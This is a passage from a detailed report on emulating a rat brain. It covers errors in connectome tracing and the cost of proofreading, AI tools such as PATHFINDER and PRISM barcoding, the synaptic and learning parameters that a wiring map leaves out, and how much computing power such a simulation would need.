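| 10 cm | 10 | 0.005% |

Software that traces nine out of ten one-millimetre stretches correctly would trace fewer than one in a hundred five-centimetre axons without error. To trace 90% of those axons without error, it could make only about one error per half-metre.

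The damage also depends on where the error falls. A split near the tip of an axon loses a few synapses, but a split near the cell body loses everything beyond it. Merges can be worse because a series of them can link many neurons together. In the simplest mathematical model, in which each merge joins two neurons at random, a large share of the brain's neurons start to fuse into a single object once there is more than one merge for every two neurons. Real merges happen only between neighbours, so the exact threshold would differ, but developers have good reason to prefer software that splits too often over software that merges too often.

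People then proofread the result. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes how this worked in one large fruit fly project. Proofreaders first looked for oddly shaped cells, which suggested that separate neurons had been merged. They marked points that should have been on different neurons so that the software could redo the segmentation on the spot. They then joined the largest remaining pieces, using suggestions from the software, until the main shape of each neuron emerged.

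No large project corrects every error. *Autoproof* (2025) calls it intractable to ensure that a whole segmentation is correct at the current scale of data and accuracy, so teams set a target for completeness. Partial correction is enough for many scientific questions. Emulation is more demanding, and nobody knows what share of a rat's synapses a model could lose or misassign before it stopped behaving like a rat.

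### The cost of correcting a rat brain by hand

Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of about 40 hours to proofread the local part of one mouse pyramidal cell's axon. Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and their axons are among the hardest to trace. With outsourced proofreaders at $10 an hour, that comes to $400 per neuron, but a laboratory that hires a reconstruction service might pay $500 to $1,000.

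Applying the mouse figure to every neuron in a rat gives:

200 million neurons × 40 hours = 8 billion hours, or $80 billion

At 2,000 hours a year, this is four million years of work for one person. The estimate is probably too high, since almost 70% of a rat's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are tiny cells with much simpler axons. The roughly 60 million neurons outside the cerebellum would take 2.4 billion hours and cost $24 billion. But the 40 hours per neuron cover only the local axon, and many pyramidal cells also send branches to distant parts of the brain.

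Proofreading consists of a huge number of small corrections. Park and colleagues note that one release of about 1,500 proofread mouse cells required more than a million human edits, or roughly 700 per cell. Better images reduce this work. In a newer dataset from the mouse hippocampus, proofreaders corrected one type of pyramidal axon five times as efficiently, which suggests a price of about $80 per neuron. Even at that price, proofreading the part of a rat's brain outside the cerebellum would cost almost $5 billion.

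### PATHFINDER and the 84-fold gain

The biggest recent improvement came from PATHFINDER, an AI system introduced in May 2025 by Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia. It addresses a weakness in the networks described above, which process only a small region at a time. *Global Neuron Shape Reasoning with Point Affinity Transformers* (Troidl, Knittel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same weakness with a network that compares points across whole neurons.

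PATHFINDER first segments the images into fragments. It then generates many ways to join them, and a separate network with a wider field of view scores how plausible each resulting shape is. Close up, two broken ends of axon might both seem to continue a third. With the wider view, PATHFINDER can reject one of the joins if it would produce an axon that doubles back on itself or has a dendrite growing from it halfway along.

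In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested the PATHFINDER system on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex, scanned with a method that combines ion-beam milling with a multi-beam microscope. Its error rate was a tenth of the previous best method's. They calculated that proofreaders could work up to 84 times as fast as in earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain.

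Schons gives the new rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. Dividing by 84 gives an old rate of 800 cubic micrometres per hour. Both rates can be scaled up to whole brains using the earlier volumes of 500 cubic millimetres for a mouse and 2,000 for a rat.

| Basis of the estimate | Mouse, hours | Rat, hours | Rat, cost at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours for every neuron | 2.8 billion | 8 billion | $80 billion |
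| 800 µm³ per hour (before PATHFINDER) | 625 million | 2.5 billion | $25 billion |
| 67,200 µm³ per hour (with PATHFINDER) | 7.4 million | 30 million | $300 million |

The old rate implies a cost of about $6 billion for a mouse brain, just below the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate of $7–21 billion. The new rate would reduce the work for a rat brain to about 15,000 person-years. That is still 3,000 people working for five years, but a government could pay for it.

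The 84-fold figure is somewhat uncertain because it compares PATHFINDER with older estimates, and nobody has directly compared two groups of proofreaders on the same tissue. The ion-beam scan also had unusually fine depth resolution. A rat brain cut into millions of sections on tape would probably contain more damage and need more corrections. The test provides little evidence about axons that run for centimetres, since no scan of mammal tissue at this resolution is large enough to contain one.

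Another drawback of judging neurons by their shape is that some real neurons have strange shapes. Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created* reports that researchers were surprised to find axons tangled into knots in a sample of human cortex. A network trained without examples of such knots might mistake one for an error and cut it apart.

Progress in 2026 has been more gradual. In April, Januszewski and Rieger described MoGen, a model that generates artificial neuron shapes to train PATHFINDER. They trained MoGen on 1,795 mouse axons that people had checked, so that it could turn a random cloud of points into a realistic piece of neuron. Experts couldn't tell its output from real fragments. When artificial shapes made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data, its error rate on mouse axons fell by 4.4%, mostly because it made fewer merge errors.

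Januszewski and Rieger calculate that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If that is 4.4% of the total, the total is about 3,600 person-years, close to the 3,700 implied by the mouse figure in the table. For a rat, the saving would be around 650 person-years. Other groups are working on the same problem with different tools. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025), for example, describes software that turns each traced cell into a simplified diagram of its branches and searches the diagram for merges.

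### Giving each neuron a barcode

Barcoding makes neurons easier to tell apart before anyone scans them. If every neuron contained its own recognisable mix of proteins, software could match two pieces of an axon without following every nanometre between them, so a lost section of tissue would do much less damage to the reconstruction.

The most advanced version is PRISM, from the nonprofit E11 Bio in California and its partners. Park and colleagues made 18 variants of a fluorescent protein, each with a different short tag attached. They produced a pool of harmless viruses, each carrying the gene for one variant, and injected the pool into a mouse's hippocampus, where several viruses infected each neuron at random. Each infected neuron then filled with its own combination of the 18 proteins. With every protein either present or absent, the number of possible barcodes is:

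2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143

After killing the mouse, the team expanded the tissue fivefold and stained it with antibodies for a few proteins at a time. They imaged it, stripped off the antibodies and repeated the process, for a total of 12 rounds. The scan covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, with voxels of 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres. The team also imaged five proteins that mark synapses.

During segmentation, the software treats a change of barcode as the border between two touching cells, which prevents merges. It then joins nearby fragments with matching barcodes, which repairs splits. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first step increased the distance traced without an error about fourfold, and that both steps together increased it eightfold. The software also joined axons across small gaps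 in the images, and tests with simulated gaps suggest that it could bridge hundreds of micrometres.

PRISM's eightfold gain is relative to tracing the same neurons in single-colour light images, which are a weak starting point at this resolution. Multiplying the gain by PATHFINDER's 84 would therefore be wrong, and the gain doesn't show that PRISM already beats electron microscopy. It also applies only to neurons that carry a barcode. Of the 298 cell bodies in the volume, 146 (49%) contained at least one of the proteins, and 80% of those 146 had a barcode that no other cell in the volume shared.

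Reaching every neuron in a whole brain would be much harder. Injecting one region leaves the rest unlabelled, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that one of the better viruses for delivery through the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells. The proteins must also spread evenly to the tips of the axons. In the pilot, their brightness in the cell body closely matched their brightness at the far end of the traced neuron, but the block was too small to test whether this holds over several centimetres. If barcodes reached only a fifth of a rat's neurons, the rest would still need tracing by shape.

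A rat would need more barcodes too. Even if all 262,143 were equally common, about 760 of a rat's neurons would share each one. In practice some are far more common than others, and Park and colleagues estimate from simulations that in a population of only about 5,000 cells, half would share a barcode with another cell.

Payne and colleagues propose doubling the number of proteins, which would allow 69 billion combinations, or more than 300 for every neuron in a rat. But that assumes each protein reaches half of the cells. In the pilot, each reached an average of 22% of the labelled cells, so a typical neuron would contain about 8 of the 36 proteins. The chance that another neuron has exactly the same 8 is:

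0.22⁸ × 0.78²⁸ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹

Among 200 million neurons, about one other would share a given neuron's barcode. The two would usually be far apart, so software could distinguish them by position when repairing a small gap, but it could not rely on the barcode alone to identify an axon on the other side of the brain.

Breeding animals whose neurons make the proteins themselves might avoid the delivery problem. Researchers did something similar in 2007 with "Brainbow" mice, whose neurons glowed in about 100 distinguishable colours. Genetic tools for rats are less developed, so a rat project would again have to wait for work in mice. Payne and colleagues, who are developing the method, think connectomes could cost a hundredth of what they do now if barcodes are combined with better tracing software and stains that show every cell. No one has yet combined all of these in one piece of tissue.

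### The maps that exist

Researchers have completed connectomes of whole nervous systems only in very small animals. The first, of the worm in 1986, was assembled from several individuals, and there are now about ten complete connectomes. FlyWire, an online project in which many laboratories and volunteers corrected the same segmentation, produced a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain in 2024.

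In September 2026 an international team published a wiring map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Cell*. The nerve cord is the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, so scientists can use the map to follow a circuit from the eyes to the legs. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as the first finished connectome of an entire male fly's central nervous system, and Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* puts the count at 166,700 neurons. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces, scanned them on seven electron microscopes for a year and reassembled them by computer. A rat project would have to do the same with far more pieces, since a rat's brain has about 50,000 times the volume of a fly's.

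The fractions in the table are calculated from the volumes and neuron counts given earlier.

| Map | Tissue | Share of the whole brain | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Whole nervous system, about 300 neurons | 100% | Complete |
| FlyWire (female fly) | Brain, about 140,000 neurons | 100% | Complete |
| Male fly | Brain and nerve cord, 166,700 neurons | 100% | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | Brain, about 100,000 neurons | Nearly 100% | Unfinished in September 2025 |
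| MICrONS (mouse) | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | 0.2% by volume, 0.17% by neurons | About 1,700 axons (1.4%) in January 2025 |
| BRAIN CONNECTS (mouse) | Up to 10 mm³ in each of two projects | About 2% each by volume | In progress |
| H01 (human) | 1.05 mm³ of temporal cortex, about 16,000 neurons | About 0.0001% by volume, 0.00002% by neurons | 104 neurons (0.65%) at first release |

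Several teams have scanned larval zebrafish brains, and Januszewski and Rieger list one among those that Google and its partners have mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per corrected neuron, including the scan, compared with $16,500 per neuron for the first worm. Mammal brains are harder to trace because their neurons are larger and have more complicated branches.

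MICrONS, a consortium set up in 2016 with money from a US intelligence research agency, produced the largest dense map of mouse tissue, covering a cubic millimetre. The map includes about 1,700 proofread axons, which belong to about 0.002% of the neurons in a mouse. The team also had to reconstruct parts of the volume separately because some sections were lost. Payne and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions. A mouse brain contains about 500 cubes of that size and a rat brain about 2,000, and axons cross every boundary between them.

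The two 10-cubic-millimetre projects, led by the Allen Institute and Harvard, began under BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023. The Allen Institute's project covers parts of a loop linking the cortex with deeper regions that help select actions, and aims to match the traced cells to types defined by their active genes. Ten cubic millimetres would be only 0.5% of a rat's brain.

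The human sample, H01, came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, far less than the 40 hours for a mouse axon. This is probably because the sample was only 170 micrometres thick and much of each axon lay outside it, not because human neurons are easier to correct.

None of these large maps is of a rat. Neuroscientists have reconstructed every cell fragment in blocks of rat hippocampus a few micrometres across, but these blocks are too small to contain a whole neuron. Google trained separate versions of MoGen for the mouse, the zebra finch and the fly because neuron shapes differ between species. A rat project would therefore need hand-corrected rat neurons to check whether software trained on mice works as well on rats, and to retrain it if it doesn't.

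## What a wiring map leaves out

Even an error-free rat connectome would not be enough to run a model. It would show which neurons connect, but not how strongly each synapse affects the next cell, how easily each cell fires, or how experience changes those properties. Biologists have had the connectome of the worm C. elegans for decades and still can't model the animal accurately.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, an emulation needs the rule by which a brain's state changes from moment to moment. A connectome supplies part of that rule by narrowing down which neurons can directly affect which others. The rest consists of numbers and chemical processes that researchers have to measure separately or infer.

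### The missing quantities

| Missing quantity | What it controls | How researchers could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic sign | Whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell | Shape in electron microscope images; stains for particular proteins |
| Synaptic strength | How far one spike shifts the next cell's voltage | Estimates from synapse size and receptors; electrical recordings from connected pairs of cells |
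| Ion channels | How easily a neuron fires, and in what pattern | Electrical recordings from samples of each cell type; gene activity; stains |
| Gap junctions | Direct electrical links between cells | Stains for their proteins; electrical recordings from pairs |
| Neuromodulators | How excitable whole groups of neurons are, and often whether synapses change | Fluorescent sensors in living animals; maps of receptors |
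| Glia (cells that support neurons) | The chemical surroundings of synapses, and perhaps some signalling | Tracing them in the same scan; imaging their activity |
| Plasticity rules | How experience changes synapses and wiring | Repeated stimulation and recording; imaging the same synapses over days |

The sign is the easiest of these to recover. *Study of the Size and Shape of Synapses in the Juvenile Rat* explains that excitatory synapses in the cortex generally have a thick band of protein on the receiving side, while inhibitory ones have a thinner band. Most neurons also have the same kind of effect at all their synapses, so software can correct a few misclassified synapses by pooling the evidence from the thousands that a neuron makes.

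Ion channels are harder to account for. To measure how a neuron responds to current, researchers press a glass pipette against the cell, which they can do for only a few cells at a time. To simulate a rat brain, they would have to record from a sample of each cell type and give the other neurons of that type similar settings. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the mouse a good candidate for this approach because neuroscientists already know a lot about its cell types and their electrical properties, especially in the cortex. Nobody knows how much a brain depends on the differences between cells of the same type.

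Most of the needed data on neuromodulators don't exist. Fluorescent sensors can track acetylcholine, dopamine, histamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and a handful of neuropeptides (short protein fragments that act as signals) in a living mouse. But chemical analyses have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, roughly half of them classical neuropeptides. Wiring is a poor guide to where these chemicals act, because many drift through the tissue to cells that share no synapse with the neuron that released them. Stains could show which cells have the right receptors, but not how much dopamine those cells receive when the rat is hungry or frightened.

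About 130 million of the cells in a rat's brain are not neurons, and many of these are glia. In a mouse experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, researchers used light to reactivate neurons that store a fear memory. Glial cells called astrocytes changed their activity in step with the neurons, and did the same when the mouse recalled the fear naturally. This suggests that astrocytes take part in recall, but not that a model would need them to reproduce it.

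### What researchers can record from a living rodent

Recordings of activity could fill in many of the missing settings. The figures below are for mice and come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Method | Neurons at once | Measurements per second | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging across the top of the cortex | Up to about 1 million | 2 | Too slow for single spikes; the mouse's head must stay fixed |
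| Calcium imaging with a microscope worn on the head | About 1,000 | 15–40 | Small area; still misses many spikes |
| Voltage imaging | Over 300 | 400 | Few neurons |
| Electrodes | Hundreds to a few thousand | Enough to time each spike | Only cells close to the probes |

Calcium imaging uses a protein that glows when calcium enters a neuron, which happens when the neuron fires. The glow rises and fades much more slowly than a spike. At two measurements per second, a neuron firing at the average rates recorded in rats would spike about once or twice between measurements. The recording would show that the cell was active but not when it fired.

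Depth is the other problem, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In a ball with the volume of a rat's brain, 53% of the tissue would lie deeper than 1.5 millimetres, compared with about 34% for a mouse. The real shares are larger, because microscopes image the brain through the top of the head and can't reach its underside. Electrodes reach deep regions but sample them thinly. One international collaboration inserted probes 547 times in 115 mice to cover 267 brain areas, so its data combine partial recordings from many brains.

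Zanichelli and colleagues compare recording methods by multiplying the number of neurons by the measurements per second, up to a cap of 200. The million-neuron recording scores 2 million. For every neuron in a rat's brain, the score would be:

200 million neurons × 200 per second = 40 billion per second

That is 20,000 times what the mouse recording achieved. They expect no foreseeable technology to record every neuron in a mouse at a useful speed, except possibly "neural dust", a speculative idea for scattering tiny wireless sensors through the brain. Researchers can, however, take as many years as they like to scan dead tissue. Modellers of a rat would therefore have a wiring map of the whole brain but recordings of only a small part of it, and would have to infer the behaviour of most neurons from their structure.

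The report's proposed solution is to learn the relationship between structure and activity in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can hope to measure both almost completely, and then apply it to mammals. But a rule learned from a fly's synapses might not hold for a rat's. Researchers would also need to calibrate the rule on mammal tissue whose activity they had recorded before scanning it, such as the MICrONS team's cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

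### Estimating strength from shape

In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler, Köstinger and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that a synapse's structure reveals its function. They recorded from pairs of connected pyramidal cells in slices of mouse cortex and measured how much a spike in one cell changed the voltage of the other. They then used an electron microscope to find the synapses between the same two cells. Synaptic strength increased linearly with size. If this held for every excitatory synapse, modellers could estimate their strengths from a scan using a single conversion factor.

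Counting the synapses between two neurons probably isn't enough to tell how strong their connection is. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes earlier recordings from pairs of pyramidal cells in rat cortex, in which connection strength varied 20-fold and was only weakly related to the number of synapses. The experimenters concluded from simulations that most of the variation came from release probability, which is the chance that a spike makes a synapse release its chemical.

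A synapse's size gives some indication of its release probability, but the relationship depends on the type of neuron. According to *Correlative Live-Cell and Super-Resolution Imaging to Link Presynaptic Molecular Organisation With Function*, release probability among synapses from one type of neuron tracks the number of chemical-filled sacs docked at the membrane. Synapses from different types can have the same number of sacs and still differ in release probability. In the cerebellum, for example, granule cells are weaker at their synapses than stellate cells, even though those synapses have more of a certain calcium channel, because the channels sit further from where release happens. These granule cells are the most common neurons in a rat's brain, so the exception covers a large share of its neurons.

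Modellers would therefore need a separate conversion for each kind of connection. The Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex distinguishes 60 types of neuron by shape, which allows 3,600 combinations of sending and receiving type, though many of these pairs rarely connect. Each conversion requires laborious measurement. *Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses using an ultrastructural measurement* (Branco, Marra and Staras, 2010) notes that release probability is difficult to measure directly at single synapses. The paper's method loads active synapses with a fluorescent dye, then converts the dye into a dark deposit visible under an electron microscope, so researchers can compare a synapse's activity with its anatomy.

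### When different settings give the same activity

A model can match recordings and still have the wrong settings, because different settings can produce the same activity. Neuroscientists call this parameter degeneracy. Suppose a neuron's response is its excitability multiplied by the strength of its input. An excitability of 3 and a strength of 2 give a response of 6, and so do an excitability of 2 and a strength of 3, so recording the response cannot show which pair is correct. If learning then adds 1 to the strength, the first pair gives a response of 9 and the second gives 8. A model with the wrong pair would therefore stop matching the animal once the animal learned something.

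Real circuits have the same problem. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit that drives a crustacean's stomach muscles, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. Very different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. A rat's brain has vastly more of these parameters, and far less of its activity can be recorded.

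Knowing the wiring narrows the range of activity a brain could produce, but recent theory suggests that it often isn't enough to predict that activity. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for a brain. They gave a "student" network the same connection strengths but left it to learn the properties of each neuron. With wiring alone, the student's activity often differed greatly from the teacher's. When they also trained the student on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could predict the activity of the others.

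This is encouraging for a rat, because researchers can record only a small subset of its neurons. But the student started with the correct connection strengths and form of equation, and a modeller of a rat would have neither. The subset also has to include neurons whose activity indicates what the rest are doing, which might be hard if they lie too deep to be seen with a microscope. Researchers have so far tested the idea on real brains in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a model based on the wiring of part of a larval zebrafish's brain accurately predicted the activity of a circuit that controls its eyes, and fly models have had similar successes.

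Researchers can also distinguish between competing sets of settings by interfering with the brain. In optogenetics, they genetically alter neurons so that light switches them on or off, then watch how other neurons respond. A fly has about 20 billion pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse. One proposal would use the connectome to test only those roughly 2 million pairs. In a rat, the neurons outside the cerebellum would have 240 billion synapses, assuming 4,000 each. That is too many to test individually, but researchers could feasibly test a sample of each type of connection.

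### Why a model also needs rules for learning

A model that left out lasting changes to synapses might still flinch, sniff or run convincingly. A spike crosses a synapse in about a thousandth of a second, and a rat can sense a touch and respond in well under a second. Synapses do strengthen or weaken briefly within that time, but these changes fade in seconds and modellers have workable equations for them. The model could also hold some information for a few seconds in the ongoing activity of its neurons. But lasting changes build up over minutes, hours and days, and without them the model would never learn where the food was. It would therefore fail the "species generic" standard that the second premise sets.

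To add learning, modellers need a rule that relates the activity at a synapse to how the synapse changes. A common one depends on the timing of spikes. If the receiving neuron fires a time Δt after the sending neuron, the synapse's strength w changes by:

Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt is positive

Δw = −A₋ × e^(Δt/τ₋) when Δt is negative

The synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires first and weakens when it fires second. A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes get further apart. If τ₊ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds gives 61% of the largest increase and a gap of 60 milliseconds gives 5%.

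The rule has only four settings, but in real tissue, how a synapse changes depends on the neurons' firing rates, the synapse's position on the dendrite, and neuromodulators such as dopamine, as well as on timing. Making a change last can also require the cell to switch on genes and build new proteins, which is one reason drugs and lost sleep can impair memory without stopping an animal from seeing or walking.

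The rules for how synapses change during learning are much harder to measure than signalling. Researchers can send a neuron hundreds of test pulses in a few minutes and record each response. To study learning, they have to change a synapse, wait to see whether the change lasts, and usually start again with a fresh synapse. If five factors mattered and researchers tried ten values of each, there would be 100,000 combinations. At an hour each, testing them all on one type of synapse would take more than 11 years of continuous recording.

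A scan captures each synapse only once, so it can't show how synapses change over time. Microscopes can follow some synapses in a living mouse for days, but only near the brain's surface and without recording everything that reaches them. Slices of brain tissue are easier to work with, but their activity may differ from a living brain's. In every species that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, the longest recordings were at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifespan.

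Errors in a learning rule can also build up. If a rule strengthened a synapse by an extra 1% every hour and nothing corrected it, the synapse would be 27% too strong after a day. Brains have processes that pull synapses back towards a normal range, and a rat model would need to reproduce those accurately too. Learning rules are a bigger obstacle to the second premise of the rat route than the wiring is, because nobody yet has a method for measuring them across a whole brain.

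### Learning a model from recordings alone

Some neuroscientists train an artificial neural network to predict recorded brain activity without using a wiring map. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) does this for the mouse's visual cortex. A foundation model is a network trained on a large, varied dataset and then adapted to new tasks. The mice stood on a treadmill with their heads fixed and watched videos while a microscope recorded calcium signals, about six times a second in most sessions.

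The model has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eye to work out what it sees, and another accounts for its running and pupil size. Both feed into a large core, which turns the video into visual features. A final part combines these features to predict the activity of each recorded neuron. The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then kept the core fixed and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse.

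The model's accuracy score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach given the noise in the recordings, so a perfect model would score 1. For new mice watching new videos, the model's median score passed 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of training data per mouse, whereas models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 means that the model captured roughly 42% of the predictable variation. In the mouse that MICrONS later scanned, the scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. The model also worked on images unlike any in its training, such as moving dots and drifting stripes. For neurons with a strong preference for lines at a particular angle, its estimate of that angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

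The model also contains some information about anatomy. It describes each neuron's responses with 512 numbers, which Wang and colleagues call a functional barcode. From these numbers alone, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy, where chance would give 25%. For 11 cell types, the accuracy was 32%, against 9% by chance. Another MICrONS study used the barcodes to predict which neurons share synapses, and its predictions were better than those based only on the distance between the neurons' branches. Structure and activity are therefore related in mouse cortex, as an emulation would require, but 32% accuracy is much too low for assigning cell types in a rat.

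This model is a simulation under the definition used here. The units in its core don't correspond to particular neurons, and the same core serves every mouse despite differences in their wiring, so its internal rule F is not the brain's rule f with the states relabelled. The model can predict how a neuron will respond to a new video, but it has no synapses that a researcher could remove to test the effect, and its neurons don't learn from what the mouse sees. It also covers only excitatory neurons in part of one sensory system, in mice that weren't performing a task.

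A much larger effort, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, now aims to do something similar for people. Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced it on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reports that in mid-November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

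The project will scan each person with two machines. A powerful MRI scanner measures changes in blood flow and oxygen to within about a millimetre, but is slow. A wearable helmet times the faint magnetic fields from active neurons to a thousandth of a second, but locates their source poorly. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists ten rounds of experiments. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer questions about what they remember and describe what they experienced.

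Neither machine can detect a single neuron or synapse. An MRI scanner merges the activity of about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or some 16,000 neurons going by the H01 sample, into one signal. The institute hypothesises that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, along with people's behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either machine can measure, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. Parameter degeneracy is a reason to doubt this, since countless patterns of activity among 16,000 neurons would produce the same signal. The model may well become good at predicting scans, which could be valuable in medicine. But it would include no wiring, so it would be even further from an emulation than the mouse model.

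Organisations including Meta and Neuralink have released or begun building foundation models of human or mouse brains this year, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). In November the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity can also explain it, and whether explaining it would require modelling the body. A contributor to *Why neural foundation models work*, also in The Transmitter, worries that the models have too many parameters for anyone to extract simple principles from them and may remain "incredible prediction machines".

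## The computing power a rat-sized model needs

Even if researchers had the full wiring of a rat's brain and a reasonable value for every missing setting, a computer would have to solve a huge set of equations again for every fraction of a millisecond of simulated time. The computing power required depends on the number of neurons and synapses, the complexity of their equations and the length of each time step. Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) per second. A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

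### Equations for a neuron

The simplest common model of a spiking cell is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron with one equation:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes. V₀ is the voltage at which the cell rests without input. I is the current from synapses, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V.

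For example, a cell might rest at −70 millivolts and fire at −50, with a τ of 20 milliseconds and a steady input for which R × I is 25 millivolts. In the first millisecond the voltage rises by 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 millivolts. In the next it rises by about 1.19, because the leak now offsets part of the input. Without a threshold the voltage would level off at −45, but it crosses −50 after about 32 milliseconds and the cell fires. If R × I were only 15 millivolts, the voltage would level off at −55 and the cell would never fire.

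Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counts four operations and one comparison for each one-millisecond step of this model. He also calls it one of the worst models for simulations. It can't fire in bursts, and its threshold is fixed, whereas a real neuron's threshold shifts with recent activity. His own model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery after a spike. It needs 13 operations per millisecond and, with the right settings, can produce any of the 20 firing behaviours he lists.

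The Hodgkin-Huxley model goes further and represents the ion channels that produce a spike:

C × dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

C is the charge the membrane stores per volt. The last three terms are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of that type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each has its own equation that depends on voltage. The channel currents therefore produce the spike without a threshold rule, and a modeller can study what happens when a drug blocks some of the channels.

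Multi-compartment models apply equations like these to each segment of a cell and add the current flowing between neighbouring segments. A dendrite can then produce a local spike, and the effect of an input depends on where it arrives. Some models have thousands of compartments, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that two to five may be enough in many situations.

| Neuron model | What it adds | Operations per millisecond |
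|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Basic spiking | 5 with 1 ms steps, 50 with 0.1 ms steps |
| Izhikevich | Bursts, shifting thresholds | 13 with 1 ms steps |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Ion channels | About 1,200 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | Signals within dendrites | About 3,450 |

The figure of 1,200 is Izhikevich's count from *Simple Model of Spiking Neurons*, a web page about his model. His model's advantage over Hodgkin-Huxley is smaller than it appears in the table. Skocik and Long found in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* that the two need about the same amount of computation when the time steps are short enough for accurate results.

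### Equations for a synapse

A fixed synapse has a weight, w, that never changes. Each spike adds w to the receiving cell's input, either at once or as a response that rises and fades over several milliseconds. Modellers can combine many of these responses in one running total per cell, so fixed synapses need almost no computation between spikes.

The Tsodyks-Markram model adds the short-term changes of real synapses by giving each one a limited supply of transmitter. If x is the fraction of the supply available and u is the share of it that a spike releases, the response is:

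response = w × u × x

After each spike, x falls by u × x and then recovers. Suppose u is 0.5 and x recovers with a time constant of 500 milliseconds. If a second spike arrives 100 milliseconds after the first, x will have recovered to only 0.59, so the second response will be 59% as strong as the first. In some synapses u also rises with each spike, which can make the second response stronger.

This model needs about eight operations per step, or 80,000 per second with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. That is far fewer than the 3.45 million per second that a five-compartment neuron needs, but each neuron has thousands of synapses.

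### A rat brain at two levels of detail

The estimates below assume 200 million neurons with an average of 2,000 synapses each, or 400 billion in total. The average is about half the figure for cortex because most cerebellar cells have far fewer inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a rat has 0.26% as many synapses as a human, which gives about 440 billion if a human has 170 trillion. If the whole rat brain were as dense with synapses as mouse cortex, it would have about a trillion, so the computing power needed could be 2.5 times the estimates below.

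Both models use steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 per second. The simple one has integrate-and-fire neurons and fixed synapses, with each neuron firing three times a second and each arriving spike taking two operations:

Neurons: 200 million × 5 × 10,000 = 1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

Synapses: 400 billion × 3 × 2 = 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s

A rat-sized model would need about 0.012 petaFLOP/s in total. It would take up 3.2 terabytes of memory at 8 bytes per synapse, with 4 bytes for the address of the receiving cell and 4 for the synapse's state.

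The detailed model has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses:

Neurons: 200 million × 3.45 million = 6.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Synapses: 400 billion × 80,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

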